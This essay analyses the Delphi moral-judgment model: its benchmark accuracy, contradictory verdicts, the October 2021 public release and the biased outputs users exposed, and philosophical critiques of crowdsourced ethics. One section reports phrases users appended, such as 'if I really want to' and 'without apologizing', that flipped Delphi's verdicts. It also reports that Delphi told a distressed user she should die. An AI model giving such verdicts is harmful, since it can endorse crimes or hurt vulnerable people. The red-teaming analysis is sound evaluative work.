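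The yes/no score of 98% probably overstates the model's ability, since many reversed rules are easy to recognise. One is "It is wrong to have people who love you in your life." Nobody would sincerely write that, and a model could learn to reject such sentences because they sound odd.

In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% as the share of predictions that match crowdworkers' labels. But the raters behind that figure judged whether answers were plausible, and people can find an answer plausible even if they would not have given it. With 30 worked examples, GPT-3's text answers were on the same side as the recorded answer 78.8% of the time, but raters accepted 83.9% of them, so they must have accepted some answers that contradicted the record. For Delphi, 94.6% of free-form texts were on the recorded side, but raters accepted only 91.2%, so they apparently rejected some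 answers that the original workers would have given, or at least their wording.

Both measures reflect only the judgments of the kind of people who made the data. The Norm Bank's annotators were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, as far as their demographics are known. The raters came from the same sort of online labour market, and Jiang and colleagues did not record their age, gender or other characteristics. The 92.8% is therefore good evidence that Delphi's verdicts on familiar kinds of situations seem plausible to American crowdworkers, but not that people elsewhere would accept them. For instance, Delphi returns "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

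Delphi did less well at comparing two actions from Scruples. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that it picked the more acceptable action 77.8% of the time, where always giving the more common answer would score 51.8%. The best model of 2020 did about as well on the same kind of pairs, and humans scored roughly 80%. Delphi probably scored below 92.8% here largely because the pairs often compare two minor faults, and people disagree about which is worse. The developers later dropped this mode from Delphi's intended uses.

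### How much the training data added

The developers argued that language models do not learn enough morality from ordinary text and need what they call a moral textbook. They based this on the comparison with OpenAI's models, in which GPT-3 scored 60.2% on average with no worked examples, 75.2% with three, and 82.8% with 30. Jiang and colleagues later added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples.

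These comparisons favoured Delphi, because it had trained on 1.39 million items in exactly the format of the test. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from only 30 examples, which can hardly have taught it much about right and wrong and more likely showed it which answers the test required. With those examples, its class codes fell on the same side as the recorded judgment for 68.9% of free-form items, but its text answers did so for 78.8%, so some of its errors came from using the codes wrongly. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 no such examples in the comparison they emphasise. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since general-purpose models from 2025 match over 90% of the short ETHICS labels without any training on them.

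An experiment on the amount of training data also weakens the case for a large training set. The developers trained T5-large on fractions of the Norm Bank. With 0.1% of it, or about 1,400 items, accuracy was already 86.9%. The full set raised it to 93.2%, so a thousand times as much data roughly halved the errors. But a model cannot learn the verdicts on tens of thousands of unfamiliar acts from 1,400 examples alone. Most of what it needed must have been in the text from which T5 first learned English, and the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge for this task. If so, the high score partly reflects what English text already contains, and collecting more verdicts from the same population would add little.

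### Changing one detail of a situation

A model could do well on the Norm Bank by learning which verbs usually describe bad acts, so the developers also tested whether Delphi would change its verdict when they added a detail. They wrote 259 situations by starting from a simple act and altering its circumstances. Delphi returns "it's rude" for ignoring a phone call from a friend, but "it's ok" if the two have just had a fight. It rates mowing the lawn late at night as "rude", but as "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the circumstances grew more complicated.

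Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 88.7% accurate, 16.1 points ahead of GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given 30 worked examples. GPT-3 did better with three examples, scoring 75.4%, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points. In a finer analysis in the 2025 article, adding a detail to a situation always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's judgments, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases. These results were impressive for the time, though the developers wrote the situations themselves and knew what sort of change their system handled well.

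Delphi probably learned this from the wording of the original actions, many of which include a condition, such as changing plans "if there's a good reason". It can't have learned it from the templates, because an action has the same answer with and without its added situation. If anything, a model would learn from those items to ignore context. The developers tested this explanation by training a model only on items without words like "if", "when" or "with", which made up about 7% of the training data. That model reached 87.1%. A model trained on a random 1% of the data, which included conditions, reached 89.7% with about a seventh as many items.

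Delphi was less reliable on the questions that people chose to ask it. Before the public release, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,160 tricky questions from early users of the website and from crowdworkers, who were asked what they would like to ask a moral AI system. Raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers to these, compared with 92.1% of its free-form answers on the Norm Bank in that version of the paper. The 80.6% may be too high, because the developers made the answer key from Delphi's own answers, keeping those that crowdworkers approved and correcting the others by hand. GPT-3 with 30 examples scored 75.8%, so Delphi's lead over it shrank from 8.2 points on the Norm Bank to 4.8 on these questions.

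### Uses in other systems

Delphi was also useful as a starting point for other tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained it to detect hate speech with 100 examples from each of four rounds of the DynaHate benchmark, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.791 for T5-11B after the same training. They also used it to steer a story-writing program that proposed five versions of each next sentence. Delphi picked the version it scored as most morally positive. Human raters found that these stories had better outcomes for their characters than stories chosen for cheerful wording, and that they were about equally well written. In a third experiment, after training on 100 examples of reasoning about duties from another part of ETHICS, Delphi solved 49.6% of the problems, compared with 24.7% for UNICORN. What Delphi learned therefore carried over to tasks with formats different from the Norm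 Bank's, although these tasks also rely on English-language text and labels.

### Contradictory verdicts

Delphi labels practicing drums "okay" at noon and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It reasonably labels running a blender "rude" at 3am, but gives the same verdict for 3pm. It labels killing a bear "wrong", and likewise a cute bear, but its verdict changes if the bear is ugly. It labels performing genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it creates jobs.

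Jiang and colleagues attribute some of these errors to word associations. "Creating jobs" usually appears alongside acts that people approve of, so the phrase can outweigh the rest of the sentence. They also found that Delphi sometimes fails to understand what a sentence means. For example, it returns "rude" for telling someone to "break a leg", an English idiom for wishing a performer good luck.

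Training does not directly penalize contradictions. It reduces a sum of penalties for separate items, none of which compares the answer to one question with the answer to another. A model can contradict itself about drums without penalty unless one of the contradictory questions is in the data. The accuracy score has the same limitation. If a held-out set contains one question about a cat and the model answers it correctly, the answer counts as a success even if a small change in wording would have reversed the verdict.

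These contradictions also limit how far Delphi can serve as a description of common morality. No community believes that drumming becomes rude between 12:15 and 12:30. When Delphi gives an unexpected verdict on a new case, the only way to tell whether it has found a pattern in people's judgments or made a mistake of this kind is to ask people.

### Looking for a moral theory in Delphi

If Delphi can judge situations that were not in its data, it must have learned something general. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to find out what it had learned. They took statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks, adapted them to Delphi's format, and entered them on its public website.

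Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi two moral questionnaires. The first distinguishes between the ethics of autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community, and divinity (religion and purity). People rate its 44 statements from 1 to 7, but Delphi can only return one of three classes, so the researchers wrote ten versions of each statement and added up the answers. Delphi scored highest on autonomy, then divinity, then community. On the second questionnaire, which covers five moral concerns, it scored higher on care and fairness than on authority, purity and loyalty.

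The third questionnaire measures sympathy for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Its two parts cover whether everyone's welfare counts equally and whether harming someone can be justified for the greater good. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement in the first part and none in the second. Its answers also differed between acts and omissions. Delphi labeled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds as wrong, but labeled refraining from the torture as only "expected", which is in the discretionary class.

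The second questionnaire's ranking is the least secure of these results. In one half, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so its answers gave no way to rank the five concerns. The researchers then added weaker opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and gave points for rejecting them. But they found that Delphi mishandled such qualifiers. It almost always agreed with a statement when the researchers put "sometimes" in front of it. Differences between the five concerns' scores may therefore partly reflect how the model processes these words.

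Fraser and colleagues then used the questionnaire results to predict Delphi's verdicts on short stories from psychological experiments. Delphi's questionnaire answers had opposed harm for the greater good, so they expected it to judge against sacrificing one person to save several. It did so in nine of ten stories. The exception was the best-known case, in which pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Delphi returned "It's ok" for pulling the switch, but "It's not ok" for pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

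The researchers count the switch verdict as an inconsistency, and it is one if Delphi is supposed to follow a theory. But the verdict may correctly predict what people think, since they also find pushing the man less acceptable than pulling the switch. A good descriptive model should reproduce people's inconsistencies, so some of its successes will count as failures on a test of coherence.

The failures of the other predictions are harder to excuse. Five stories described acts that disgust people but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. In earlier studies, people whose ethics centred on autonomy and harm seldom judged these acts wrong, so Delphi's profile implied that it would accept them. It called all five acts wrong. It also called 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including a man putting ketchup on his chicken Caesar salad. A group of 330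 people had given these breaches an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The Norm Bank's design probably contributed to the ketchup verdict. Jiang and colleagues included manners and customs along with morality, citing psychologists who doubt that a sharp line separates them. Their negative class therefore covers acts that are cruel, rude, unsanitary or merely dangerous, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. This is a serious drawback in a search for a universal core, because customs about food and dress are among the norms most likely to vary between societies. A single accuracy figure for all these norms also does not show how well a model predicts judgments about cruelty or betrayal.

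Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who seem to have supplied most of its data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. None of the source datasets recorded annotators' politics, so the researchers relied on general surveys showing that liberals are overrepresented among Mechanical Turk workers. They also tested version 1.0.4 of the website, which the developers had already altered to prevent racist and sexist verdicts, so some answers may reflect those changes rather than the original training data.

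## The public release of Delphi in October 2021 and the reaction

The Allen Institute for AI opened a public website called Ask Delphi on 14 October 2021, the day it released the paper. Visitors typed in an act or a question, clicked "Ponder", and got a verdict a few seconds later. Within days people were sharing screenshots of racist, homophobic and absurd answers. Over the following weeks the developers added warnings and filters and changed the model.

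### The first weeks

Some reactions were more favourable. In the blog post *Ask Delphi*, published on 17 October, Downes (2021) found the answers generally good, though some were poor on trickier questions. The site also failed a few times under the load. Downes quotes the site's description of Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics".

In the best-known failure, Delphi classified genocide as wrong but changed its answer to okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy", according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi* (2021) reported that Delphi approved of a white supremacist slogan about securing a future for white children and rated being straight "more morally acceptable" than being gay. Dawson (2021), in Dazed's *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, adds that it ranked being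 a white man above being a Black woman. Metz (2021), in the New York Times article *Can a machine learn morality?*, reported that when a software developer asked whether she should die so that she would not burden her friends and family, Delphi answered that she should.

The developers changed the site repeatedly. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, describe the first changes in an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. The developers added a disclaimer within days, and shortly afterwards they required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking a question. They also removed the tool for comparing two acts, which had produced the rankings by race and sexuality. By 4 November, Dawson wrote, the developers had reportedly updated the software three times, and Delphi now answered "It's wrong" to the question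 about genocide making everybody happy.

Later that month, Metz found that the site had changed the phrase introducing its verdicts from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". The site now called Delphi a research prototype and warned people not to use its output as advice. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), by January 2022 each answer came with a note that Delphi had extrapolated it from a survey of US crowdworkers.

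GeekWire reported 3 million unique queries in the first few weeks. Metz reported more than 3 million visits, a different measure, since one visitor can ask many questions. In the July 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues put the total at over 4 million queries.

Some of the coverage misstated the source of Delphi's verdicts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes the model as "trained via Reddit threads" in its entry *Research Prototype AI, Delphi, Reportedly Gave Racially Biased Answers on Ethics*. Many of the situations came from Reddit, but crowdworkers supplied the judgments, as The Verge pointed out.

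### Biased answers

The most widespread complaint was that Delphi was prejudiced. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice, But It Turned Out Super Racist* (2021) reported that Delphi answered "It's okay" for a white man walking towards you at night, but gave a racist answer when the man was Black. Dawson entered the names of countries and got "good" for the United Kingdom and the United States, "dangerous" for Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq, and "bad" for Iran. A country's name does not describe an act to judge, so these verdicts probably came from the words that tend to appear near each name in English text.

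Another reason Delphi ranked people was that it could not answer that two entries were equal. It had learned to compare acts from the Scruples pairs, and when a user entered two kinds of people instead, it still had to put one first. This explains why Delphi produced a ranking, but not why it ranked the straight person or the white man higher.

The developers replied, in a question-and-answer page that Dawson quotes, that society is unequal and biased, and that AI systems learn from data about the past and present. They described Delphi's verdicts as those of an "average" American, which in practice probably meant white, heterosexual, able-bodied and housed people. They also argued that a system that has learned what people find offensive can help filter the output of worse systems.

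The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. Delphi was built to predict what its annotators would say, and it is doubtful that most of them would have called it wrong or worrying for a Black man to walk down the street. If they would not have, the answer was a bad prediction as well as a prejudiced one, and bias in society does not fully explain it. The developers' later work supports this reading. Jiang and colleagues retrained the model on queries from the website, with crowdworkers correcting its answers, and listed "black people walking towards you at night" among the queries it had got wrong.

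### Phrases that reversed the verdict

Other users looked for wording that would make Delphi approve of anything. In *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, on AI Weirdness, the writer Janelle Shane found that adding "if I really want to" made it condone all sorts of crimes, including murder. The Verge found that it condemned drunk driving but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Added wording could also make Delphi disapprove of harmless acts. On 20 October a Twitter user, Liam Burke, pointed out that it judged almost anything done "without apologizing" to be rude, and the examples that circulated included standing still and making pancakes. People usually mention a missing apology only when one was owed, so the phrase probably appears mostly with rude acts in the training data.

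In two more examples from Allen and Karlan, the first version of Delphi judged it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. It also judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful.

Metz reports that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked Delphi three questions about whether he should kill one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no when the killing would save one person, yes when it would save 100, and no again when it would save 101.

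Some people think killing one person to save many is never right, and others think it becomes right once enough lives are at stake. Neither group would approve of killing one person to save 100 but not to save 101, since the only difference is that one more person survives. Austerweil's result therefore counts against Delphi whatever one's moral view, unlike an answer about abortion or taxes, which some readers will think correct. It also needs no comparison with survey data, because no plausible population of annotators holds such a view.

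The developers gave two answers to such complaints. In a blog post that Allen and Karlan describe, they admitted mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people on the internet tried to expose Delphi's limitations. Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism that the demo was meant to show how wide the gap is between human and machine moral reasoning. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if the demo was meant to show the system's limits, its makers should have expected people to look for them. Allen and Karlan make a similar point with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets.

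Updates corrected many of Delphi's widely shared wrong answers, including the one about potatoes. But correcting the answer to a viral prompt does not show that the model now handles similar prompts. In January 2022, after several updates, Nautilus found that Delphi accepted telling a Christian that God does not exist but returned "It is wrong" for telling a Muslim the same thing.

### The name and the verdicts

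A third complaint was about presentation. The developers had named the system after the Greek oracle, and its answers were short and unqualified. The Verge compared it to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers any question, and noted that each verdict came with a link to share it on Twitter. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, was somewhat impressed that Delphi could respond to her questions at all, but she told Metz that a human ethicist would have asked for more information before answering.

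Karlan told Futurism he worried that readers who know little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and think the statement had moral authority, despite any disclaimers. He and Allen later added that ordinary users, who are not trying to break the system, might never find its flaws themselves and so would be more inclined to trust it.

Jiang replied that the developers had not built Delphi to give people advice. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that treating Delphi as a new moral authority was "an irrational response". She compared training it to teaching a child right from wrong, which nobody thinks gives the child authority over others.

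People who hear a child's opinion know that it comes from a child, which weakens the comparison. Visitors to Ask Delphi saw a bare verdict under an oracle's name, and many saw it in a screenshot that left out the rest of the site. The phrase "descriptive ethics" correctly described the system's purpose, but few people outside philosophy would have known that it meant predicting opinions. The developers in effect accepted that the original format had misled people when they changed "says" to "speculates" and attached a warning to each answer.

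### Whether a machine should judge at all

Some critics thought better answers or clearer labels would not help. On 16 October, two days after the launch, the AI researcher Michael Cook called Delphi "a shocking piece of AI research" on Twitter. He said it encouraged the false idea that we can or should make AI responsible for ethical judgments. He wrote that "there's no possible 'working' version of this", so in his view the problem was not that the system was bad or unfinished.

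Others gave different reasons for a similar conclusion. Churchland told Metz that morality grows out of attachments, especially between parents and children, and that neural networks feel nothing. Zeerak Talat, an AI ethics researcher at Simon Fraser University who later developed an academic critique of Delphi with colleagues, said that "we can't make machines liable for actions" because people always direct and use them. Churchland's objection is about what a machine would need to have a morality of its own, and Delphi does not need one if it only predicts human verdicts. Talat's objection applies even to a perfect predictor, because somebody must still answer for what happens when a company acts on its output.

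The developers' main reply was that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences. Jiang wrote on Twitter that people are entrusting AI with increasing authority, so researchers must investigate how to make its decisions ethical. This is a good reason to study how such systems handle moral language, but it does not address the objection that people should keep those decisions for themselves. In their 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues rejected using Delphi as a moral authority. In the 2025 article, they write that it is not ready to be an authoritative guide, and leave open whether a better successor might give advice. Cook would find "not ready" too weak a concession, since it implies that a later version could be ready.

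Allen and Karlan accused the developers of dismissing ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic", and of overlooking two decades of work on why machine ethics needs both general principles and learning from cases. The 2025 article now argues for combining the two, and cites earlier arguments for doing so from robotics. Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, is an author of the 2025 article but was not an author of the 2021 paper. In the abstract for her talk *Morals from Machines* (2023) at York University, Rini grants that asking a computer program for moral advice sounds absurd, but writes that AI seems able to implement Rawls's ethical theory. The 2025 article claims only that Delphi carries out one part of Rawls's method.

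### How far the examples count as evidence

The viral answers show that Delphi could fail badly, but not how often it did. Users were searching for failures and shared the worst ones they found, while few would have bothered to post a sensible answer. If only one answer in 10,000 had been shocking, three million queries would still have produced 300 shocking answers, more than enough for every article about the site. The same articles could also have appeared if the rate had been a hundred times higher.

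GeekWire puts Delphi's accuracy "in the wild" at a little over 80%, close to the 80.6% of answers that raters had accepted on the tricky questions Jiang and colleagues collected before the release. If that rate held across the 3 million queries, nearly 600,000 answers were implausible, though most of those were probably silly or mildly wrong rather than offensive.

An answer telling a person that she should die to spare her family is serious however rare such answers are, because someone in real distress might ask the same question. The trick phrases are better evidence of how the model worked than isolated screenshots, because anyone could repeat the test by adding "without apologizing" to a new act and seeing whether the verdict changed.

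Favourable impressions of Delphi also have limits as evidence. GeekWire's reporter asked it several political questions and thought it did remarkably well. Delphi answered, for example, that universal healthcare should be a basic human right and that drug addicts shouldn't go to jail. Many Americans would have marked both answers wrong, so the reporter's rating partly reflects the reporter's own agreement with them.

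A 2025 user study has a similar limitation. Participants put moral questions to Delphi, some through a humanlike robot and others through a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but they hesitated to rely on such systems in future and faulted Delphi for giving no reasons. The high ratings show that Delphi made a good impression in conversation, which is compatible with everything the critics found. They also give some support to Karlan's worry, since participants trusted a system of the kind that had approved of killing one person to save 100 but not to save 101.

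## The objection that a majority verdict is not ethics, and the replies

Most press criticism of Delphi concerned particular bad answers, which an update could correct. Zeerak Talat and five co-authors argued that even a perfectly accurate Delphi would be a mistake. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responded to the first Delphi paper. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to any model that learns to produce moral judgments from text, including models trained on ETHICS, and called such models "unsafe at any accuracy". Delphi's developers answered some of the objections in the 2022 revision of their paper and touched on others in 2025.

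Several of the objections are fatal to Delphi if it tells people what is right, but harmless if it reports what people think.

### Whether a verdict can be purely descriptive

According to Talat and colleagues, a moral judgment ranks possible states of the world as better or worse, so it is always a claim about how things ought to be. A program that produces such judgments is therefore prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. They add that the makers of a truly descriptive tool would have compared it with existing ways of measuring a population's views, such as surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Such a tool would also not need a "moral textbook" for machines, which is what Delphi's developers call the Norm Bank.

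The first Delphi paper gave critics some evidence. Its stated aim was to assess whether language models can "make moral decisions". As Talat and colleagues point out, it printed some of Delphi's outputs in bold because three of the developers considered them approximately correct. One was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are pregnant, a question on which medical opinion is divided. The developers may have meant that the outputs correctly predicted what a crowd would say, but the opinion of three researchers is poor evidence of that.

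In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues say their aim is to "predict moral judgments". They reply that one can report common moral beliefs without intending to change anyone's mind or actually changing it, as opinion surveys do.

Talat and colleagues' general claim that giving a moral judgment is normative "regardless of context" is too strong. A host who tells a foreign guest that it's rude to refuse a second helping may be reporting a local custom that the host finds silly. The sentence has the form of a moral judgment, but the guest understands it as a report. Users can understand a program's verdict the same way if they know whose opinions it predicts. Ask Delphi did not make this clear at first, and the later notes about US crowdworkers partly corrected that.

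But labels help only when a person reads the verdict. The developers also used Delphi to choose the next sentence of a story, and Jiang and colleagues list other uses, such as steering game-playing programs away from harmful actions and making chatbots safer. In these systems the verdict decides what another program does, so it works as an instruction. The critics are right about these uses, and the developers can't consistently present them as benefits of Delphi while maintaining that it only describes people's moral judgments.

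The claim that a report need not influence anyone is true but doesn't settle much. Jiang and colleagues themselves accept that people are more likely to say one should avoid an act if they believe others avoid it. If so, even an accurate and well-labelled report of majority opinion would push some readers towards that opinion. Surveys would have the same effect, though they also show dissenters that they are not alone. Neither side measured how Delphi's answers affected readers.

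### Where majority votes enter

Critics and developers both describe Delphi as a product of majority opinion, but they disagree about how majority opinion entered it. Talat and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Norm Bank's labels were majority votes among three annotators. That was actually the procedure for rating Delphi's answers during testing, and the 2022 version of the critique omits the claim. Jiang and colleagues refer to a "gold standard" built from majority votes in their test set, but the answers in that set, like the rest of the Norm Bank, are judgments they took unchanged from the source datasets.

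| Source of verdicts | Who settled the verdict | Share of Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | One worker, for most rules | 86.7% |
| Moral Stories | The writer of the story, following a given norm | 8.6% |
| Scruples pairs | Most of five or more workers | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Workers who labelled posts for offensiveness | 1.7% |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | At least four of five workers | 1.3% |
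| Ratings of Delphi's answers | Most of three raters | Not included |

The number of people who settle a verdict affects how often minority views get into the data. Suppose 40% of the available workers think an act is acceptable and 60% think it is wrong, and that researchers pick workers at random. A single worker will record "acceptable" 40% of the time. A majority of three will do so with probability

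3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ = 0.352

and a majority of five with probability

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.317

With 101 workers, the figure falls to about 2%. The ETHICS rule instead discards votes in which fewer than four out of five workers agree. It would drop 57.6% of such acts, record the majority view for 33.7% and record the minority view for 8.7%.

Most of the Norm Bank contains minority views about as often as workers hold them, but doesn't label them as such. Delphi's answers omit these views because it prints only its most probable verdict. The critics are therefore right about what users see, even though majority voting had little to do with making the training data. The developers could have shown some of the disagreement without collecting new judgments by printing the model's probabilities, though these would be only a rough guide because they also reflect the model's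 own uncertainty.

Majority voting also affects the headline accuracy. At least two of three raters accepted 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers. If each rater independently had an 82% chance of accepting any given answer, majorities of three would accept about 91% of them. The published figure is thus compatible with individual raters rejecting almost one answer in five. But if the three raters always agreed, each would have accepted 91.2% as well.

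### The weight of an ox

In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues use the contest to show that pooling people's answers makes sense for a question like this, which has one answer that anyone with a scale can check. They argue that morality has no single answer of this kind, so it is a category error to treat a moral question like a guess about weight.

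The objection applies only to someone who treats the pooled verdict as the answer to "Is this act wrong?" It does not count against Delphi as a description of what crowdworkers judge. Whether most of them would call an act wrong is a factual question that one can check by asking them, and pooling many workers' verdicts is a sensible way to estimate the answer.

Jiang and colleagues reply with their comparison to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, which applies if there are objective moral truths. If there are none, they argue, the combined judgments are still useful raw material for describing the morality people have constructed. They do not say which view is right.

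A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows what the more ambitious half of this reply would require. Suppose *n* judges, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

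where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1. But if *p* is 0.4, the probabilities are 35.2%, 31.7% and about 2%, and they approach 0. These are the figures for the 40% minority above, because the calculation is the same. If the minority happens to be right, adding voters makes the correct verdict less likely to win.

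The theorem therefore helps a defender of crowdsourced ethics only if three assumptions hold.

A majority can be right about a moral question only if the question has a correct answer. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have correct answers, but they mostly assert this, and philosophers have long disagreed about it. They could make their objection with the weaker premise that nobody has an independent way to check the answer.

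Each judge must also be right more often than not. When judges guess the weight of an ox, one can test this by weighing the animal. To test moral judges, one would need moral questions with known answers, and those answers would have to come from somebody's moral judgment. People may well do better than chance on most everyday questions, but the theorem can't show that they do. The condition is least likely to hold where a prejudice is widespread, which is also where a reliable method would be most valuable.

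Finally, the judges must make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time they repeat an opinion they all grew up with, which is right in 60% of cases, and the rest of the time they judge independently, each with a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right. The majority of a million judges would then be right only about 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1). Crowdworkers who come mostly from one country share many such opinions.

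Moral verdicts also can't be averaged the way guesses of the ox's weight can. Guesses of 1,000 and 1,400 pounds average to 1,200 pounds, which may be more accurate than either. There is no midpoint between "it's wrong" and "it's fine", so a system that must print one of them overrules the people who chose the other.

### Majorities that were wrong

Talat and colleagues also point out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about the Roma, and that a model that learned from their judgments could pick these views up. They add that many people defended slavery in the 19th century and that hostility to gay people was widely accepted in the 20th. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone holds in one age can become "so palpable an absurdity" to a later age that people struggle to imagine how anyone believed it. They expect later generations to think the same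 of some views that are common today.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, largely agree with the objection. They call Delphi a snapshot of its training data, say researchers must keep updating such models as societies change, and want principles of justice to correct the crowd's errors. They also point out that no standard can include every view. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, prohibits slavery and so excludes the views of people who support it.

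A model that correctly predicts the judgments of a prejudiced majority is successful as a description, and one for 1850 would be useful to historians, but it would be dangerous as a guide to conduct. Updating the model does not solve this, because an update can only reflect changes in opinion that have already happened. In a society where most people accept slavery, a model updated every year would still rate slavery as acceptable. If people trusted the model, it might even delay change by making dissenters doubt themselves.

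The argument doesn't show, however, that ordinary moral judgments are worthless as evidence. Talat and colleagues expect readers to agree at once that slavery and homophobia are wrong, and they offer no theory to prove it. They use judgments that are now widely shared to show that widely shared judgments can be mistaken. This is reasonable, and it resembles Rawls's account of how people correct their moral views by setting some convictions against others. On this approach, ordinary judgments are a starting point, but a count of them can't be treated as final.

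### Consistent judges and inconsistent majorities

Delphi's developers presented the diversity of judgments in the Norm Bank as an advantage. Talat and colleagues reply that it can be an advantage only for describing moral views, because people are expected to disagree. They argue that anyone who derives a single moral code from conflicting judgments is in effect asking for a code that contradicts itself.

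Jiang and colleagues call this objection "philosophically mistaken". A finished moral theory has to be consistent, but it can start from judgments that conflict. Scientists also begin with conflicting measurements and resolve the conflicts with better samples or theories. Some moral philosophers do the same, while others look for the most basic principles behind conflicting intuitions. The method of reflective equilibrium is largely meant to reconcile such conflicts.

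The reply is correct about moral philosophy, but it helps Delphi only if some part of Delphi reconciles inconsistent judgments. The developers admit that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these theories require, and no step in its training compares one answer with another.

Majority opinion can be inconsistent even when every individual is consistent. Suppose Ana told a friend she would try to come to his party, then felt tired and stayed home. Three judges agree that she did wrong if and only if her words amounted to a promise and such a promise binds someone who is tired. They answer as follows.

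| | Did she make a promise? | Would it bind her when tired? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each judge's answers are consistent. Most judges think she made a promise, most think such a promise would bind her, and most think she did nothing wrong.

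In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, counts all judges equally, and settles every question in the same way from the answers to that question alone. A group can avoid the contradiction by voting on the two premises and deriving the conclusion, in which case it finds that Ana did wrong, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case it finds that she did not. Someone has to choose between these methods on grounds other than the votes.

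A model that perfectly predicted the majority's answer to every question would therefore sometimes contradict itself. Anyone hoping to extract general principles from such a model may find that no consistent set fits all of its verdicts. But inconsistency in majority opinion does not excuse Delphi's contradictory verdicts on drumming, since no sensible majority would hold them.

### Contest and accountability

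Talat and colleagues argue that a society continually works out its ethics through debate. Opinions about slavery and gay people changed because some people disputed what most others believed. People therefore need to know which norms others are applying to them and have the right to contest those norms. A model that turns existing opinions into verdicts provides neither. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", an appeal to the majority that gives no one a say.

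They also ask who is accountable for a verdict. Crowdworkers can defend or withdraw their own judgments, but they can't control how a model later uses them. The result is a supposed common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for". European Union data protection law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but if a moral model were embedded deep inside another system, the people it affected might not know there was a verdict to challenge.

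Jiang and colleagues say that people, not algorithms, should decide whether, when and how to apply Delphi's verdicts, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. They suggest that such a system could alert a person, who can then step in. They released the data and the model to researchers, which lets outsiders inspect them. They list explaining a model's verdicts as one of the problems still to solve.

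Talat and colleagues are less persuasive about accountability than about users' ability to contest a verdict. No machine is accountable for what it does, and the law can hold a company responsible for a moral model much as it does for faulty brakes. Their example of good technology, the seat belt, has no agency either. But unlike a seat belt, a moral model gives verdicts on disputed questions. Someone judged to be in the wrong would want to hear a reason and argue with it. Delphi gives none, so a user can only rephrase the question.

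How serious the objection is depends on how Delphi is used. If a committee consults it as it might consult a poll, the members can still argue. If a company refuses someone a service because of a Delphi verdict, that person has lost something important, and better accuracy would not restore it. The phrase "unsafe at any accuracy" fits the company's use but exaggerates the danger of the committee's.

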